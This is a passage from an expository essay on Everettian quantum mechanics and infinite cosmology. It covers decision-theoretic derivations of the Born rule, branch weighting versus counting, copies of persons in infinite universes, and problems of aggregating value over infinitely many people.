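No description distinguishes perfect twins, but one can distinguish Alice's successors. They share her whole past but soon see different results, so "the one who saw up" fits only one of them. Before they look, their brains may be identical, but their detectors already differ, so they are more like Dr. Evil and Dup than like the twins.

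Successors on different branches also can't rob or rescue each other, because decoherence prevents them from interacting. The buttons that set Left against Right have no counterpart here. A successor who cares about the others can do nothing for them, so she will usually act the same way as one who doesn't care.

Branches also have weights, which can distinguish two branches that match in every other way. If we ignore differences that nobody cares about, such as which symbol the detector shows, exchanging two such branches leaves the wave function unchanged when their weights are equal. If the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, the exchange produces a different wave function, so it is not a symmetry.

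### From equal branches to odds of one to two

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, uses this symmetry to argue about bets. Suppose up and down each have weight ½. Bet A gives Alice a prize if the result is up, and bet B gives her the same prize if it is down. After either bet, somebody on each branch erases the record of the spin, so that only the prize or its absence remains. The argument has four steps:

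1. Alice's successors care about the prize and not about the record, so none of them minds the erasure.
2. Since no successor will mind, Alice shouldn't mind beforehand. Each bet is therefore as good to her as the same bet followed by erasure.
3. Once the records are gone, both bets lead to the same wave function, with a prize on a branch of weight ½ and no prize on another branch of weight ½. She should value them equally.
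4. Alice should therefore be indifferent between A and B.

Let the prize be worth 1 and no prize 0. If Alice assigns importance *p* to the up outcome and 1 − *p* to the down outcome, bet A is worth *p* and bet B is worth 1 − *p*. She is indifferent between them only if *p* = ½.

If up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3, step 3 fails, because the prize ends up on a heavier branch after bet A than after bet B. Wallace solves this by dividing the heavier branch. The successor who saw up makes another measurement, with two equally weighted results, X and Y, that affect nothing she cares about.

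| Branch | Weight | Prize from a bet on up? |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then X | 1/3 | Yes |
| Up, then Y | 1/3 | Yes |
| Down | 1/3 | No |

The swap argument now applies to any two of these branches, so Alice must give each an importance of 1/3. Up therefore has 2/3 and down has 1/3, which makes the odds of down to up 1 to 2. Because neither Alice nor her successors care about the extra measurement, the odds are the same without it.

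The answer doesn't depend on which branch we divide. If we divide the down branch instead, we get branches of weight 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the swap argument shows only that the two lighter branches are equally important. To compare them with the up branch, we have to divide it into four branches of weight 1/6. There are then two down branches and four up branches, so the odds are again 1 to 2.

Some weights, such as 1/√2 (about 0.707), are not ratios of whole numbers. Wallace proves that, between two bets for the same prize, Alice should prefer the one that gives the prize on branches with more total weight. A weight of 1/√2 must therefore count for more than 0.70 and less than 0.71, and closer fractions narrow the range as far as we like.

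### The theorem of Deutsch and Wallace

The physicist David Deutsch gave the first argument of this kind in 1999. According to *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), he wanted to explain what probabilities mean in quantum mechanics and to show that the Born rule need not be an extra postulate. He adapted a theorem by the statistician L. J. Savage, which shows that people whose preferences meet certain conditions act as if they assigned a probability to each possible state of the world and maximised expected utility.

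Savage's theorem doesn't determine which probabilities a person should use. As Wallace points out, a person can satisfy its conditions and be 99 per cent sure that an apparently fair coin will land heads. Deutsch replaced the possible states with branches and argued that the only rational probabilities are then the branch weights.

Some of the axioms in Wallace's version ensure that Alice has enough options, such as preparing measurements with any weights she likes and erasing records. The others restrict her preferences, and these are the main ones:

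| Axiom | What it requires | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | If Alice prefers one act to another and that act to a third, she prefers the one to the third | Links the steps together |
| Diachronic consistency | If her successors would all prefer one way of continuing, she prefers it now | Carries her successors' indifference back to her |
| Branching indifference | She doesn't care about branching that changes none of her successors' rewards | Lets the heavier branch divide |
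| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical state in which an act leaves her branch | Makes the two erased bets equally good |
| Continuity | A small enough change to two acts doesn't reverse her preference between them | Rules out infinitely good or bad rewards |

From these axioms, Wallace proves that Alice must rank acts by expected utility, with the branch weights as the probabilities. The symmetry enters through state supervenience, since exchanging equal branches gives the same state under another description. Wallace compares this to the old idea that a die's faces are equally likely because a rotation carries any face to any other. A real die lands on one face, so something about the throw must break the symmetry, whereas in Everett's theory every result occurs and nothing has to break it.

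Averaging the man's goal over the swap with his twin also gave each position a weight of ½, but it made his selfish goal impartial, because he was already in one of the positions and preferred it. Alice isn't in either successor's position before the measurement, so caring equally about two equal branches doesn't make her less selfish.

Critics have questioned the proofs themselves. In *Everettian Rationality*, Wallace concedes a flaw that others found in Deutsch's proof but argues that the flaw disappears if we assume Everett's interpretation. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) finds problems in Wallace's own formal proof and suggests corrections.

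Diachronic consistency is hard to accept as a general rule. Tom wanted neither of his successors to press the button, but each had a selfish reason to press it, and none of the three seems irrational. Even Wallace grants that someone who copied himself, sent the copy to do a dangerous job and took steps to stop it shirking would be callous but not irrational. He argues that people can tolerate such conflicts only if they are rare. Everettian branching happens trillions of times a second however we count it, and someone constantly at odds with her successors couldn't carry out a plan.

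Wallace illustrates this with a rule that the philosopher David Albert proposed as a joke, under which a person cares more about branches where she is fatter because there is more of her there. A person who followed it would want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to diet. Her successors wouldn't care about their weight, so she would have a reason to hire minders to control what they ate.

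### Caring about successors by weight

Decision theory usually deals with uncertainty, but Alice knows that both results will occur. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that she doesn't need to be uncertain for decision theory to apply. If Parfit is right about what matters in survival, Alice has the same kind of reason to care about each successor as other people have to care about themselves tomorrow. Greaves interprets the weight of a branch as how much Alice should care about the successor on it.

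In Greaves's example, someone who hates olives can sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. Otherwise neither gets anything. If chocolate is worth 1, olives are worth −1, and down has weight 2/3, signing is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so she should sign. Greaves would say she signs because she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate, not because she expects to be that successor.

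With weights, Alice also doesn't have to choose, as Tom did, between adding up her successors' wealth and averaging it. The weights add up to 1 however often she branches, so the weighted sum of her successors' wealth is already an average. More branching doesn't increase this average unless it changes how much money her successors have.

Greaves doubts that the early proofs compel anyone to care in this way. They assumed that Alice doesn't mind how a device measures the particle as long as it measures the same thing and gives the same rewards. But one device might produce two branches and another seven, and someone who cares about the number of her successors would mind. Wallace's later proof derives this assumption from axioms that include branching indifference, which the same person would reject.

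Greaves therefore suggests that Everettians could accept caring about branches in proportion to their weight as a basic principle. She compares it to self-interest, since no argument forces a person to care about whoever will have her memories and character tomorrow. The philosopher David Papineau similarly points out that people take it for granted that they should act on objective probabilities, although philosophers have no agreed justification for doing so.

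### Not yet knowing the result

After the measurement, each of Alice's successors is briefly uncertain which branch she is on, even if she knows the whole wave function. Sebens and Carroll estimate that a realistic device decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so the branches separate before she can register the result. Sebens and Carroll use this uncertainty to derive the Born rule without assuming anything about Alice's preferences.

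Elga's indifference principle seems to require each successor to give every branch equal credence, whatever the branch's weight. Sebens and Carroll replace it with the Epistemic Separability Principle, under which events elsewhere in the universe shouldn't affect someone's credence about which of several matching observers she is. So after a measurement, Alice's credence in a result should depend only on the state of herself and the display that records it.

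Suppose up and down have equal weight. One display shows the spin, and another shows a heart for up and a diamond for down. In a comparison case, the symbols on the second display are swapped.

1. Alice and the spin display are in the same state in both cases, so her credence in down must be the same in both.
2. Alice and the symbol display are also in the same state in both cases, so her credence in a heart must be the same in both.
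3. A heart goes with up in the original case and with down in the rewired one. Her credence in up in the original case therefore equals her credence in down in the rewired case.
4. By step 1, that is also her credence in down in the original case. Up and down are equally likely.

With a third display, a similar argument gives 1/3 and 2/3. A stronger version of the principle, on which the location of each observer's surroundings doesn't matter either, also gives Elga's result about Dr. Evil. Swapping his battlestation with an exact replica leaves the universe as it was, so he should have credence 1/2 that he is on the moon.

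The two results combine into one rule: a person's credence that she is a particular observer is proportional to the weight of that observer's branch. Duplicates on the same branch therefore get equal credence. For example, suppose the two measurement outcomes have equal weight, and a machine duplicates Alice on the up branch only. There are then three Alices, each on a branch of weight ½, so each has credence 1/3 that she is any particular one of them and credence 2/3 in up.

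Sebens and Carroll don't claim to have established their principle beyond doubt. They also assume that Alice has already divided before the result affects her. The same wave function can describe one Alice alongside two results, or two Alices with one result each, much as Black's universe could have one sphere or two. If there is only one Alice until she looks, nobody can yet wonder which branch she is on. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, asks for a more careful account of how physical events correspond to the mathematics and thinks the approach probably can't overcome its problems.

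The credences also arise only after the measurement, so they cannot guide Alice before it. Suppose up and down again have equal weight, and a bet costs $20 and pays $50 if the result is down. Sebens and Carroll suggest that she should take the bet because each of her successors, before looking at the result, will expect to gain $5 from it and will wish that she had taken it.

This works only if each successor cares just about her own branch. Suppose a successor cares instead about the average wealth of all the successors. At first she values the bet at (30 − 20)/2 = $5. If Bob then measures another particle on the up branch, splitting that branch in two, she values the bet at (30 − 20 − 20)/3, a loss of about $3.33, although she has learned nothing about the result.

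### Spreading goods over real branches

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, thinks that preferences like this undermine the whole approach. If only one outcome happens, nobody exists in the others to be happy or in pain. In Everett's theory they are all real, and Price argues that this gives people something new to have preferences about. Someone could care about how goods are spread over the branches, and rationality doesn't determine what people should care about. A rule to maximise the weighted sum is only one possible preference over whole wave functions.

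In Price's example, a shark bites off his right leg. A hospital offers to attach a copy of his left leg, with a small risk that the operation will go wrong, and he is inclined to accept. He then learns that the surgeons will copy all of him, take a leg from the copy and leave the copy legless in another ward. This makes him much less happy about the operation, even when he learns that the other ward is on a branch of very low weight.

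If there is only one world, Price can ignore the legless man he might have become because that man probably won't exist, but in Everettian quantum mechanics a successor on a low-weight branch certainly will exist. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) also distinguishes existence from weight. It treats histories that contain life as actual however little weight they have, but denies that a branch of tiny weight automatically gives a theory strong support.

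Greaves has replied that justice concerns different people, whereas all of Alice's successors are Alice. Price answers that decision theory depends on what she cares about when she chooses, whether or not the beneficiaries are her later selves. That is true of decision theory, but a goal like "I want to be rich" restricts concern to the successors of the person who has it, though it doesn't determine how to weigh them against each other.

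Wallace replies that Alice can express much of Price's concern through her utility function, by making bad outcomes count for much more and good ones for less, though he doesn't feel inclined to do this himself. If she refuses to accept suffering on any branch weight at all, she violates continuity. For example, she might prefer £101 to £100, but still choose £100 for certain over £101 on almost all the weight and torture on the rest, however small the rest is. Wallace notes that a more complicated theory with infinite utilities could represent even that preference.

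Changing the utility function doesn't help someone who cares about equality itself. Price compares leaving $1,000 to each of seven children with leaving $1,100 each to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would think the unequal will worse because it is unjust. If the children are replaced with seven successors on branches of equal weight, any utility function that rises with money ranks the unequal option higher, since six successors get more and none gets less.

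Wallace could appeal to diachronic consistency, because six successors would rather have the extra money and the seventh wouldn't mind. Alice could answer that her successors will share her love of equality and won't want the money. But then they would care about events on other branches, which state supervenience rules out. Price is right that the axioms assume people care only about what happens within a branch. The theorem shows how someone with such preferences should weigh her successors, but not that other preferences are irrational.

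One of Price's own principles is hard to apply. It requires keeping every successor above some minimum, at least when the only benefit of doing otherwise is a modest gain for others. But he points out that whatever he decides to do, some successors on low-weight branches won't manage to do it. If almost any act leaves some successor below the minimum, the principle rules out almost every act. To make it usable, he would have to ignore branches of tiny weight, and he would then need a reason why weight matters.

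Some preferences about spread are less of a problem for Wallace's argument. Adam Elga gave the example of a student who prefers physics to history but would most like one successor to study each. Wallace asks what would stop the historian from switching to physics, since that wouldn't harm the physicist. If the student wouldn't switch, history chosen in this way must be worth more to him than physics, and an ordinary utility function can represent that.

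### Counting branches

The simplest alternative to weighting branches is to treat them all equally. The successors are all equally real, and none can detect the weight of her own branch. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that probability can enter Everett's theory only if all branches have equal weight.

The branch-counting rule makes Everett's theory conflict with experiment. Suppose physicists measure 100 particles for which up has weight 2/3, and each measurement splits every branch into one for up and one for down. Most of the resulting branches contain about 50 ups, and fewer than one in a thousand contains 67 or more. Real experiments give about 67, so anyone who counts branches should conclude that the theory is almost certainly false.

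Everettians reply that the number of branches isn't well defined. Greaves points out that decoherence doesn't settle how finely to divide the wave function, and that slightly different divisions can give very different branch counts. The total weight of the branches with a given result, however, hardly changes. Branching also tends to be continuous, so there is no definite moment at which one branch becomes two.

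Wallace adds that branch counting causes trouble even in a simplified model with a definite number of branches. Suppose a measurement has two results and a prize worth *r* goes to the successor who sees up. By counting, the bet is worth *r*/2. If the winner then makes another two-result measurement, two of the three branches contain the prize, and the same bet is worth 2*r*/3. The winner doesn't care about the extra measurement, but Alice would pay beforehand to make sure it happened. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) concludes that naive counting isn't a coherent probability rule.

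*Everett and the Born Rule* uses the undefined number of branches as an objection to Everettians. It argues that if the branches are so numerous and chaotic, the theory should make measurement statistics unpredictable, and since they are predictable, the theory is false. This would follow if credences had to match the number of branches, but Everettians who set credences by branch weights deny that.

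In *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022), Simon Saunders, who applied Quine's kinds of discernibility to particles, proposes a better way of counting branches, modelled on Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting a system's microscopic states. The rule gives equal probability to branches of equal amplitude, so a result with weight 2/3 has twice as many of these branches as one with weight 1/3, as in the table of three branches. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that the rule doesn't follow from Saunders's conception of probability or from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

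Price describes a view that doesn't require a definite number of branches. On this view, every result that occurs has the same kind of claim to be taken into account, and no measure can be used to compare the results. The view is consistent, but it can't support the claim that the woman who hates olives has more reason to sign the form when chocolate has weight 0.99 than when it has weight 0.01.

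### What "my future" refers to

*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are about our own location in a branching reality. The same would apply to desires. Suppose Sally wants somebody in her village to win the lottery. If reality doesn't branch, her desire is about how the world should be. In Everett's theory, somebody in the village wins on some branch whatever she does, so her desire must be for somebody to win on her own branch.

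Before the draw, it is less clear which branch is Alice's. On Greaves's account, there is one Alice before a measurement, and each successor is a future of hers. She will see up and she will see down, but never both at once. Asking which result she will see wrongly assumes that she has only one successor. Wallace makes a related point in reply to an imagined sceptic who complains that a bet benefits only copies of Alice. He says that a person's future self is always hers because of how it is related to her now, and each successor is related to Alice in the same way.

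Saunders and Wallace have also defended an account like Lewis's, in which persons overlap. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) says that they use it to recover ordinary uncertainty before a measurement. On this account, two people are already in Alice's chair before the measurement, as with Tom in his bed. Each has one future, but they share the thought "I want to win", so that thought can't favour either of them.

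In other accounts the branches diverge, meaning that they match up to the measurement but never share any part. *Quantum fractionalism* (2019) describes a version that Deutsch proposed before his work on decision theory. It has infinitely many universes, all alike at first, and a measurement divides them into groups in proportion to the squared amplitudes. Alice doesn't know which kind of universe she is in. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) objects that Deutsch chose his measure of the groups just to match the Born rule.

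Alastair Wilson also uses diverging worlds. He treats each as a complete possible world and takes "actual" to refer to the speaker's own world, just as "here" refers to the speaker's own location. Sebens and Carroll note that Elga's indifference principle therefore doesn't apply, since it covers only candidates within a single possible world.

With diverging branches, "my future" refers to one future even before the measurement, as it does for the twins before chance puts gold in one of their gardens. Sebens and Carroll say that their derivation of the Born rule works with overlapping or diverging branches, so the rule doesn't settle which account is right. The choice of account also doesn't affect what a selfish Alice should do. If £900 is on a branch of weight 2/3 and £100 is on a branch of weight 1/3, the prospect is worth about £633 to her, whether she cares about both successors in proportion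 to their weights or has a credence of 2/3 that the £900 is in her own future.

An Alice with only one future should not pay a guide to tell her what it is, although the trustee should pay to find out which man is A. While the two worlds match, their guides say the same thing to both Alices, so one of the guides is wrong. If the guides say different things, the worlds have already diverged.

The choice of account matters to someone who wants her successors to be equally well off. On Greaves's account, Alice has many successors and can try to share money evenly among them. If the branches diverge, she has only one future, so she doesn't have several successors to share the money among. She could still want equality between herself and the people who match her in other worlds, but that would not be a wish about her own future.

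## Duplicates in infinite and recurrent universes

If Everettian worlds diverge, nobody can say how far away Alice's matches are. But if ordinary space is infinite, it may also contain duplicates of her at a definite but enormous distance. These duplicates would require only enough space for the same arrangement of matter to occur again, without a copying machine or symmetry.

### Why copies should exist

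A pack of cards has a finite number of possible orders, so anyone who shuffles it forever must eventually repeat one. In *Many worlds in one* (2001), the cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin applied similar reasoning to regions the size of our observable universe.

Garriga and Vilenkin argue that only finitely many histories can take place in such a region between the time the early universe became transparent and the present. In classical physics there would be infinitely many, because two paths of a particle can differ by an arbitrarily small distance. In quantum mechanics, histories that are too similar interfere with each other and do not count as alternatives. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore divide the region into small cells of space and time, and sort the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history then consists of one bin for each quantity in each cell. They estimate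 that the number of histories has at most about 10²⁴⁴ digits, and fewer than 10¹⁵⁰ digits if the cells are the size of atoms.

They then argue that there are infinitely many regions. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast. In most models, this expansion stops in some places but never everywhere, and each place where it has stopped contains an infinite space full of galaxies.

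Suppose the regions develop independently and a history has the same nonzero probability *p* in each. The chance that it occurs in none of *n* regions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which tends to zero as *n* grows. If *p* is one in a million, the chance that ten million regions all lack the history is about 1 in 22,000. The limit is still zero if we ignore all the regions within any chosen distance, so the history occurs infinitely often with probability 1.

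Garriga and Vilenkin describe their argument as "far from being a rigorous proof". They assume that space is infinite, that matter fills all of it in roughly the same way, and that the number of histories is finite. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) adds that the finite count depends on dividing space into finitely many cells and on each region having finite energy. Gravity makes the finite-energy condition doubtful, since matter can become arbitrarily dense inside a black hole. Garriga and Vilenkin deal with this by putting all extreme densities into one bin. Their copies therefore match in every detail that a history records, but may differ in the exact values of those extreme densities.

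The physicist Max Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, estimated how far away the nearest copies are. He calculates that a region the size of our observable universe, at temperatures up to 10⁸ kelvin, has room for about 10¹¹⁵ protons. Each of these places is either occupied or empty, so there are 2 to the power of 10¹¹⁵ arrangements. To find a match, one would expect to search about that many regions. The distance is the cube root of this number, multiplied by the radius of a region, and Tegmark rounds it to 10 to the power of 10¹¹⁵ metres. (Exact arithmetic gives an exponent nearer 10¹¹⁴, but he intends only a rough figure.)

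A match for one person is much nearer, at about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres, which he calls a crude estimate. He thinks the true distance is probably shorter, because planets form and life evolves elsewhere by the same processes that produced us, so people are more common than they would be if particles were arranged at random.

### Whether space is infinite

Tegmark described infinite space as the simplest and most popular model, and later measurements fit it. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) combines the telescope's measurements of the cosmic background radiation with other data and reports that the curvature of space is 0.0019 ± 0.0015, where zero means flat. If space curves round on itself like the surface of a ball, its radius of curvature is more than 343 billion light-years, over eight times the distance to the farthest objects we can see.

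But a flat space can be finite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that measuring curvature would settle whether the universe is finite. Flat space can join up with itself, like the looped space in which a traveller kept meeting the same sphere, and mathematicians have found 18 possible forms for it. If the distance around the universe were short enough, we would see the same part of the early universe in two directions, as a pair of matching circles in the background radiation.

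Searches have found no such circles. This means that, for most directions, the distance around the universe through our location is at least 98.5 per cent of the diameter of the sphere from which the radiation reaches us. Copi and colleagues consider the question open, because loops elsewhere could be much shorter and the searches have excluded only some of the possible shapes.

Theories that fit the evidence predict that copies exist, but nobody has observed one. A large enough finite universe could also contain copies, but no measurement of curvature comes close to testing this. A radius of 343 billion light-years is about 10²⁷ metres, while the nearest copy of a person is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away.

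### Copies with and without a symmetry

Copies that arise by chance have different surroundings if we look far enough out, like the two men of whom only one lived under a comet and unlike the twins in the symmetric universe. Suppose that shifting the whole universe by a certain distance carries a man onto his copy. This shift is a symmetry only if every other region also matches the region it is shifted onto. In a random universe, each match has a chance well below one, and the shift needs infinitely many of them, so the probability that it is a symmetry is zero.

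With probability 1, no two people in such a universe are indiscernible, so Leibniz's principle holds there. But this doesn't help a man state his goal, because a description of his surroundings out to any finite distance also fits infinitely many other people. To single him out, a description would have to cover the infinite universe around him, and it would resemble the complete concepts that Leibniz thought only God could grasp.

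An exactly periodic universe, which repeats one block of space endlessly like Adams's wallpaper, does have a symmetry. Shifting everything by one block moves each person onto their duplicate in the next block, so even an infinitely long description of one person fits all their duplicates. Cosmologists use the same picture for a finite space that joins up with itself. Copi and colleagues illustrate it with a cactus whose images recede to infinity at regular intervals. The universe contains only one cactus, but someone who takes the picture literally will count infinitely many. As with Black's spheres, the finite and infinite descriptions agree about everything that happens while the symmetry lasts, but a goal about the number of cacti has the value one on the finite description and infinity on the infinite one.

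Copies could also be spread over time. Henri Poincaré proved that a system with limited room and fixed energy, obeying Newton's mechanics, will almost always return repeatedly, as close as one likes, to its earlier state, though it may never repeat that state exactly. For example, a clock's fast hand might turn √2 times as quickly as its slow hand, with both starting at twelve. After 99 turns of the fast hand, the slow hand has made about 70.004 turns and is just over one degree past twelve. The hands will come closer later, but because √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers, they will never both be exactly at twelve again. A universe like this has near copies at different times but no symmetry that carries one time to another.

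A deterministic universe with a finite number of states must eventually repeat a state exactly, and everything that followed that state the first time will then follow it again. This resembles the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche's doctrine of eternal recurrence, in which everything in our lives will happen infinitely many more times, although scholars disagree about whether he meant it literally.

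### What a goal about oneself still reaches

If a man learns that he lives in a random infinite universe, the effect on his goals depends on whether they refer to himself. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, consider a woman who wants to go jogging. Whatever she does, infinitely many people exactly like her will jog and infinitely many will not, but she wants to jog herself. Similarly, a father who runs to comfort his crying daughter need not think his action less important because infinitely many girls like her are crying elsewhere. Both goals still concern one region, because each is defined relative to the person who has it.

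Knowledge also has to be specified from the person's own position. Tegmark points out that a man with many copies could know the entire state of the universe and still be unable to predict his own future, because he would not know which copy he was. Lewis's gods lack the same kind of knowledge.

If the man holds a goal by description, nothing he does affects whether it is met. If he wants at least one man of his description to be rich, he already has what he wants, and if he wants every such man to be rich, he can't have it. Goals about uniqueness also fail. Knobe and colleagues mention an art collector who values a painting because there has never been another like it. Infinitely many paintings exactly like hers exist, and she has to decide whether she minds, given that she will never see one.

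Knobe and colleagues contrast a random infinite universe with Nietzsche's doctrine of eternal recurrence, using a novelist who is deciding whether to work or watch television. If his life recurs exactly, he will make the same choice infinitely many times, which gives it great weight. In the random universe, infinitely many copies of him will work and infinitely many will watch television, whatever he chooses. Anyone who cares only that the novel exists somewhere would conclude that his choice is unimportant. But if the novelist wants to finish his own book, he has as much reason to work as before.

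### Averaging over endless shifts

Averaging a goal over two twins left each of them half the weight. With infinitely many copies, averaging leaves each of them nothing. Consider a periodic universe with one man in each block, and number the blocks with all the whole numbers, positive and negative. The man in block 0 wants to be rich, so his goal is his own wealth, *u*₀. Shifting by up to *N* blocks either way gives 2*N* + 1 versions of this goal, each about a different man. Their average is

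(*u*₋*N* + … + *u*₀ + … + *u**N*) / (2*N* + 1).

A gift of £1,000 to one man raises this average by 1,000/(2*N* + 1). For *N* = 500, that is about £1, and it tends to zero as *N* grows to include all the shifts. The same is true of a gift to any finite number of men. A gift to every tenth man raises the average by £100 however large *N* is. Averaging therefore preserves only goals about densities, meaning amounts per person or per block.

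This loss is worse than the twins', because a twin who averages his goal over both of them still wants more money for the pair. A man who averages his goal over infinitely many copies becomes indifferent to everything he can do for himself, his family or his country. Leaving out the division by 2*N* + 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the sum of everybody's wealth is then infinite.

Some patterns don't have a density. Suppose that, counting outwards from block 0 in each direction, the next man is rich, the next 2 are poor, the next 4 are rich, the next 8 are poor, and so on. The proportion of rich men counted so far keeps swinging between about one third and about two thirds. Using the axiom of choice, mathematicians can prove that some rules assign every such pattern an average that doesn't change when the pattern is shifted. But the proof doesn't single out one of these rules, so it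 gives the agent nothing it can compute.

### Infinite totals and finite acts

An impartial person faces the same difficulty if she wants to increase the total amount of something. Knobe and colleagues give the example of someone who donates to a bird charity to increase the number of goldfinches. If there are infinitely many goldfinches, a thousand more leave the number unchanged. If the universe contains infinite happiness, no finite act changes the total, and if it also contains infinite suffering, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Bostrom called the result infinitarian paralysis, because a person who judged her acts by such totals would find them all equally good.

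One reply is to judge an act by the difference it makes. Knobe and colleagues suggest that someone acts rightly if she makes a finite group of people happier in total and affects nobody else. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending the theory of total value to infinite universes similarly let us reason as if only the part we can affect existed, provided that part is finite. They add that some improbable physical scenarios, in which our acts would have infinite predictable effects, remain an unsolved problem.

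*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives another reply, using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that get larger when you add 1. A universe with one more happy person then has a higher value. But this conflicts with treating people alike. In a row of people numbered with all the whole numbers, positive and negative, only those from number 1 upwards might be happy. If the pattern moves one place along, only those from number 2 upwards are happy. The row looks the same as before, but its value is lower, because person 1 has become unhappy and nobody has gained.

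A principle named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto implies that the second outcome is worse, since it is worse for somebody and better for nobody. A rule that ignores who is who, as orbit averaging does, has to rank the two as equal. This conflict can't arise in a finite group, where rearranging happiness can't make anyone lose unless someone else gains. *Evaluating the Infinite* satisfies Pareto's principle by accepting that some infinite rearrangements change the value of an outcome.

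*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) proposes a weaker kind of impartiality. If one outcome is at least as good as another, it must remain so when we rearrange the people in both outcomes in the same way. This is compatible with Pareto's principle, because a person who is worse off in one outcome is still worse off in it after both are rearranged. Likewise, the centred goal kept its value after the swap only if the centre moved with the man.

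The conflict also depends on person 1 in the first outcome being the same person as person 1 in the second. If the people in the row differ only in their happiness, someone who rejects haecceitism can say that the two outcomes are one outcome with different numbering, so Pareto's principle can't rank one below the other. This reply doesn't work if the people also have names, histories and children that stay in place when the pattern of happiness moves.

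### When every copy makes the same choice

Another reply to paralysis is that if a man's copies think as he does, his decision to help a stranger comes with infinitely many similar decisions spread through space, which together raise the density of happiness. Knobe and colleagues mention this idea in a footnote about the novelist, but reject it for the reason a causal decision theorist would give, that a person can't affect what his copies do.

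The quantum chances in their theory weaken the link between the copies but don't destroy it. Among copies in the same physical state, the proportion who give equals the chance *p* that a person in that state gives. Suppose a man doesn't know *p* and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If he finds himself giving, he should expect *p* to be ⅔, and if he finds himself refusing, ⅓. Let the gift add 30 units of happiness, and let one person in *D* be his copy. Giving is then associated with a higher average happiness than refusing, by 30 × ⅓ ÷ *D*, or 10/*D*. *D* is too large to write out, but it divides the gain from each of his options equally, so it doesn't change how he ranks them.

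If he already knew *p*, he would learn nothing about the others from his own choice, and the gain would be zero. The gain also depends on evidential decision theory, as cooperation between Left and Right did, because *p* was settled before he chose. Another problem with the reply is that someone who credits herself with the choices of all her copies has to evaluate infinitely many consequences each time she chooses. Under Tarsney and Wilkinson's result, by contrast, a person can ignore the rest of the universe because her acts affect only a finite part of it.

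To do that, she needs to measure density, and the result depends on the order in which she counts. Suppose happy and unhappy people alternate in an infinite row. If she counts outwards from any point, she will find that half are happy. But she could also count one happy person, then two unhappy ones, then one happy one, and so on. She would never run out of either kind and would count everyone, but the proportion of happy people would be one third.

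Counting by distance seems less arbitrary than counting in leaps, but it can also give a doubtful answer. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius 2016) describes an endless road with a wall across it. Houses are 100 metres apart west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart east of it. If we count the houses within a growing distance of any point, the share in the west approaches 100/101. If we instead add equal numbers of houses at both ends, the share is one half.

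The two methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a donor and all her copies can give either £10 to everyone in the west or £15 to everyone in the east.

| Gift | Average gain, counting by distance | Average gain, counting equal numbers of houses |
|---|---|---|
| £10 to everyone in the west | £9.90 | £5.00 |
| £15 to everyone in the east | £0.15 | £7.50 |

Counting by distance does not work in relativity. Dorr and Arntzenius explain that spacetime has no useful equivalent of a sphere, because the closest equivalents generally contain infinitely many people.

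### A measure as a starting credence

Cosmologists face the same problem when they test theories. If a theory implies that every possible measurement occurs infinitely often, then the fact that somebody obtained a certain reading is no evidence for or against it. Dorr and Arntzenius argue that the evidence must be that *I* obtained the reading. In their example, two theories predict different proportions of experimenters who get the result 34.31, one in 20 and one in 1,000. Someone who gets that result has evidence that favours the first theory by a factor of 50. (The paper gives the factor as twenty, which appears to be a slip.)

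They propose that, when the number of observers is finite, a person's starting credence in being a certain kind of observer, before she considers any evidence, should equal the expected share of all observers' time that belongs to observers of that kind. With infinitely many observers, that share is undefined without a rule for counting them. They define a cosmological measure as a rule that gives each qualitative property a share, such as one half for living in a black house on an endless chessboard of black and white houses. If two properties exclude each other, the share for having either one must be the sum of their shares. Given what a person thinks the universe is like, choosing a measure fixes how confident she should initially be that she is one kind of observer rather than another.

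Dorr and Arntzenius show that requiring credences not to depend on order at all is too strong. Suppose the people on the chessboard are listed so that every third person has a black house. If order makes no difference, each person is as likely to have a black house as either of the next two people in the list. Exactly one of these three has a black house, so the credence must be ⅓. A list in which every fourth person has a black house gives ¼ by the same reasoning. The only way to avoid this contradiction while keeping the requirement is to be certain that the universe doesn't contain infinitely many people. Dorr and Arntzenius reject the requirement and choose an order by its simplicity. Counting by distance is much simpler than any list that jumps about the board, and it gives ½.

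On the uneven road, both methods of counting are fairly simple, and Dorr and Arntzenius would average them, giving the simpler one more weight. With equal weights, a resident who doesn't know where she lives should be about 75 per cent confident that she is in the west. If the donor uses the same average to weigh the residents' gains, she should give to the west as long as counting by distance has more than about a fifth of the weight. But she doesn't have to use her credences this way, since a person might expect to be in the west and still think the two sides of the wall deserve equal concern.

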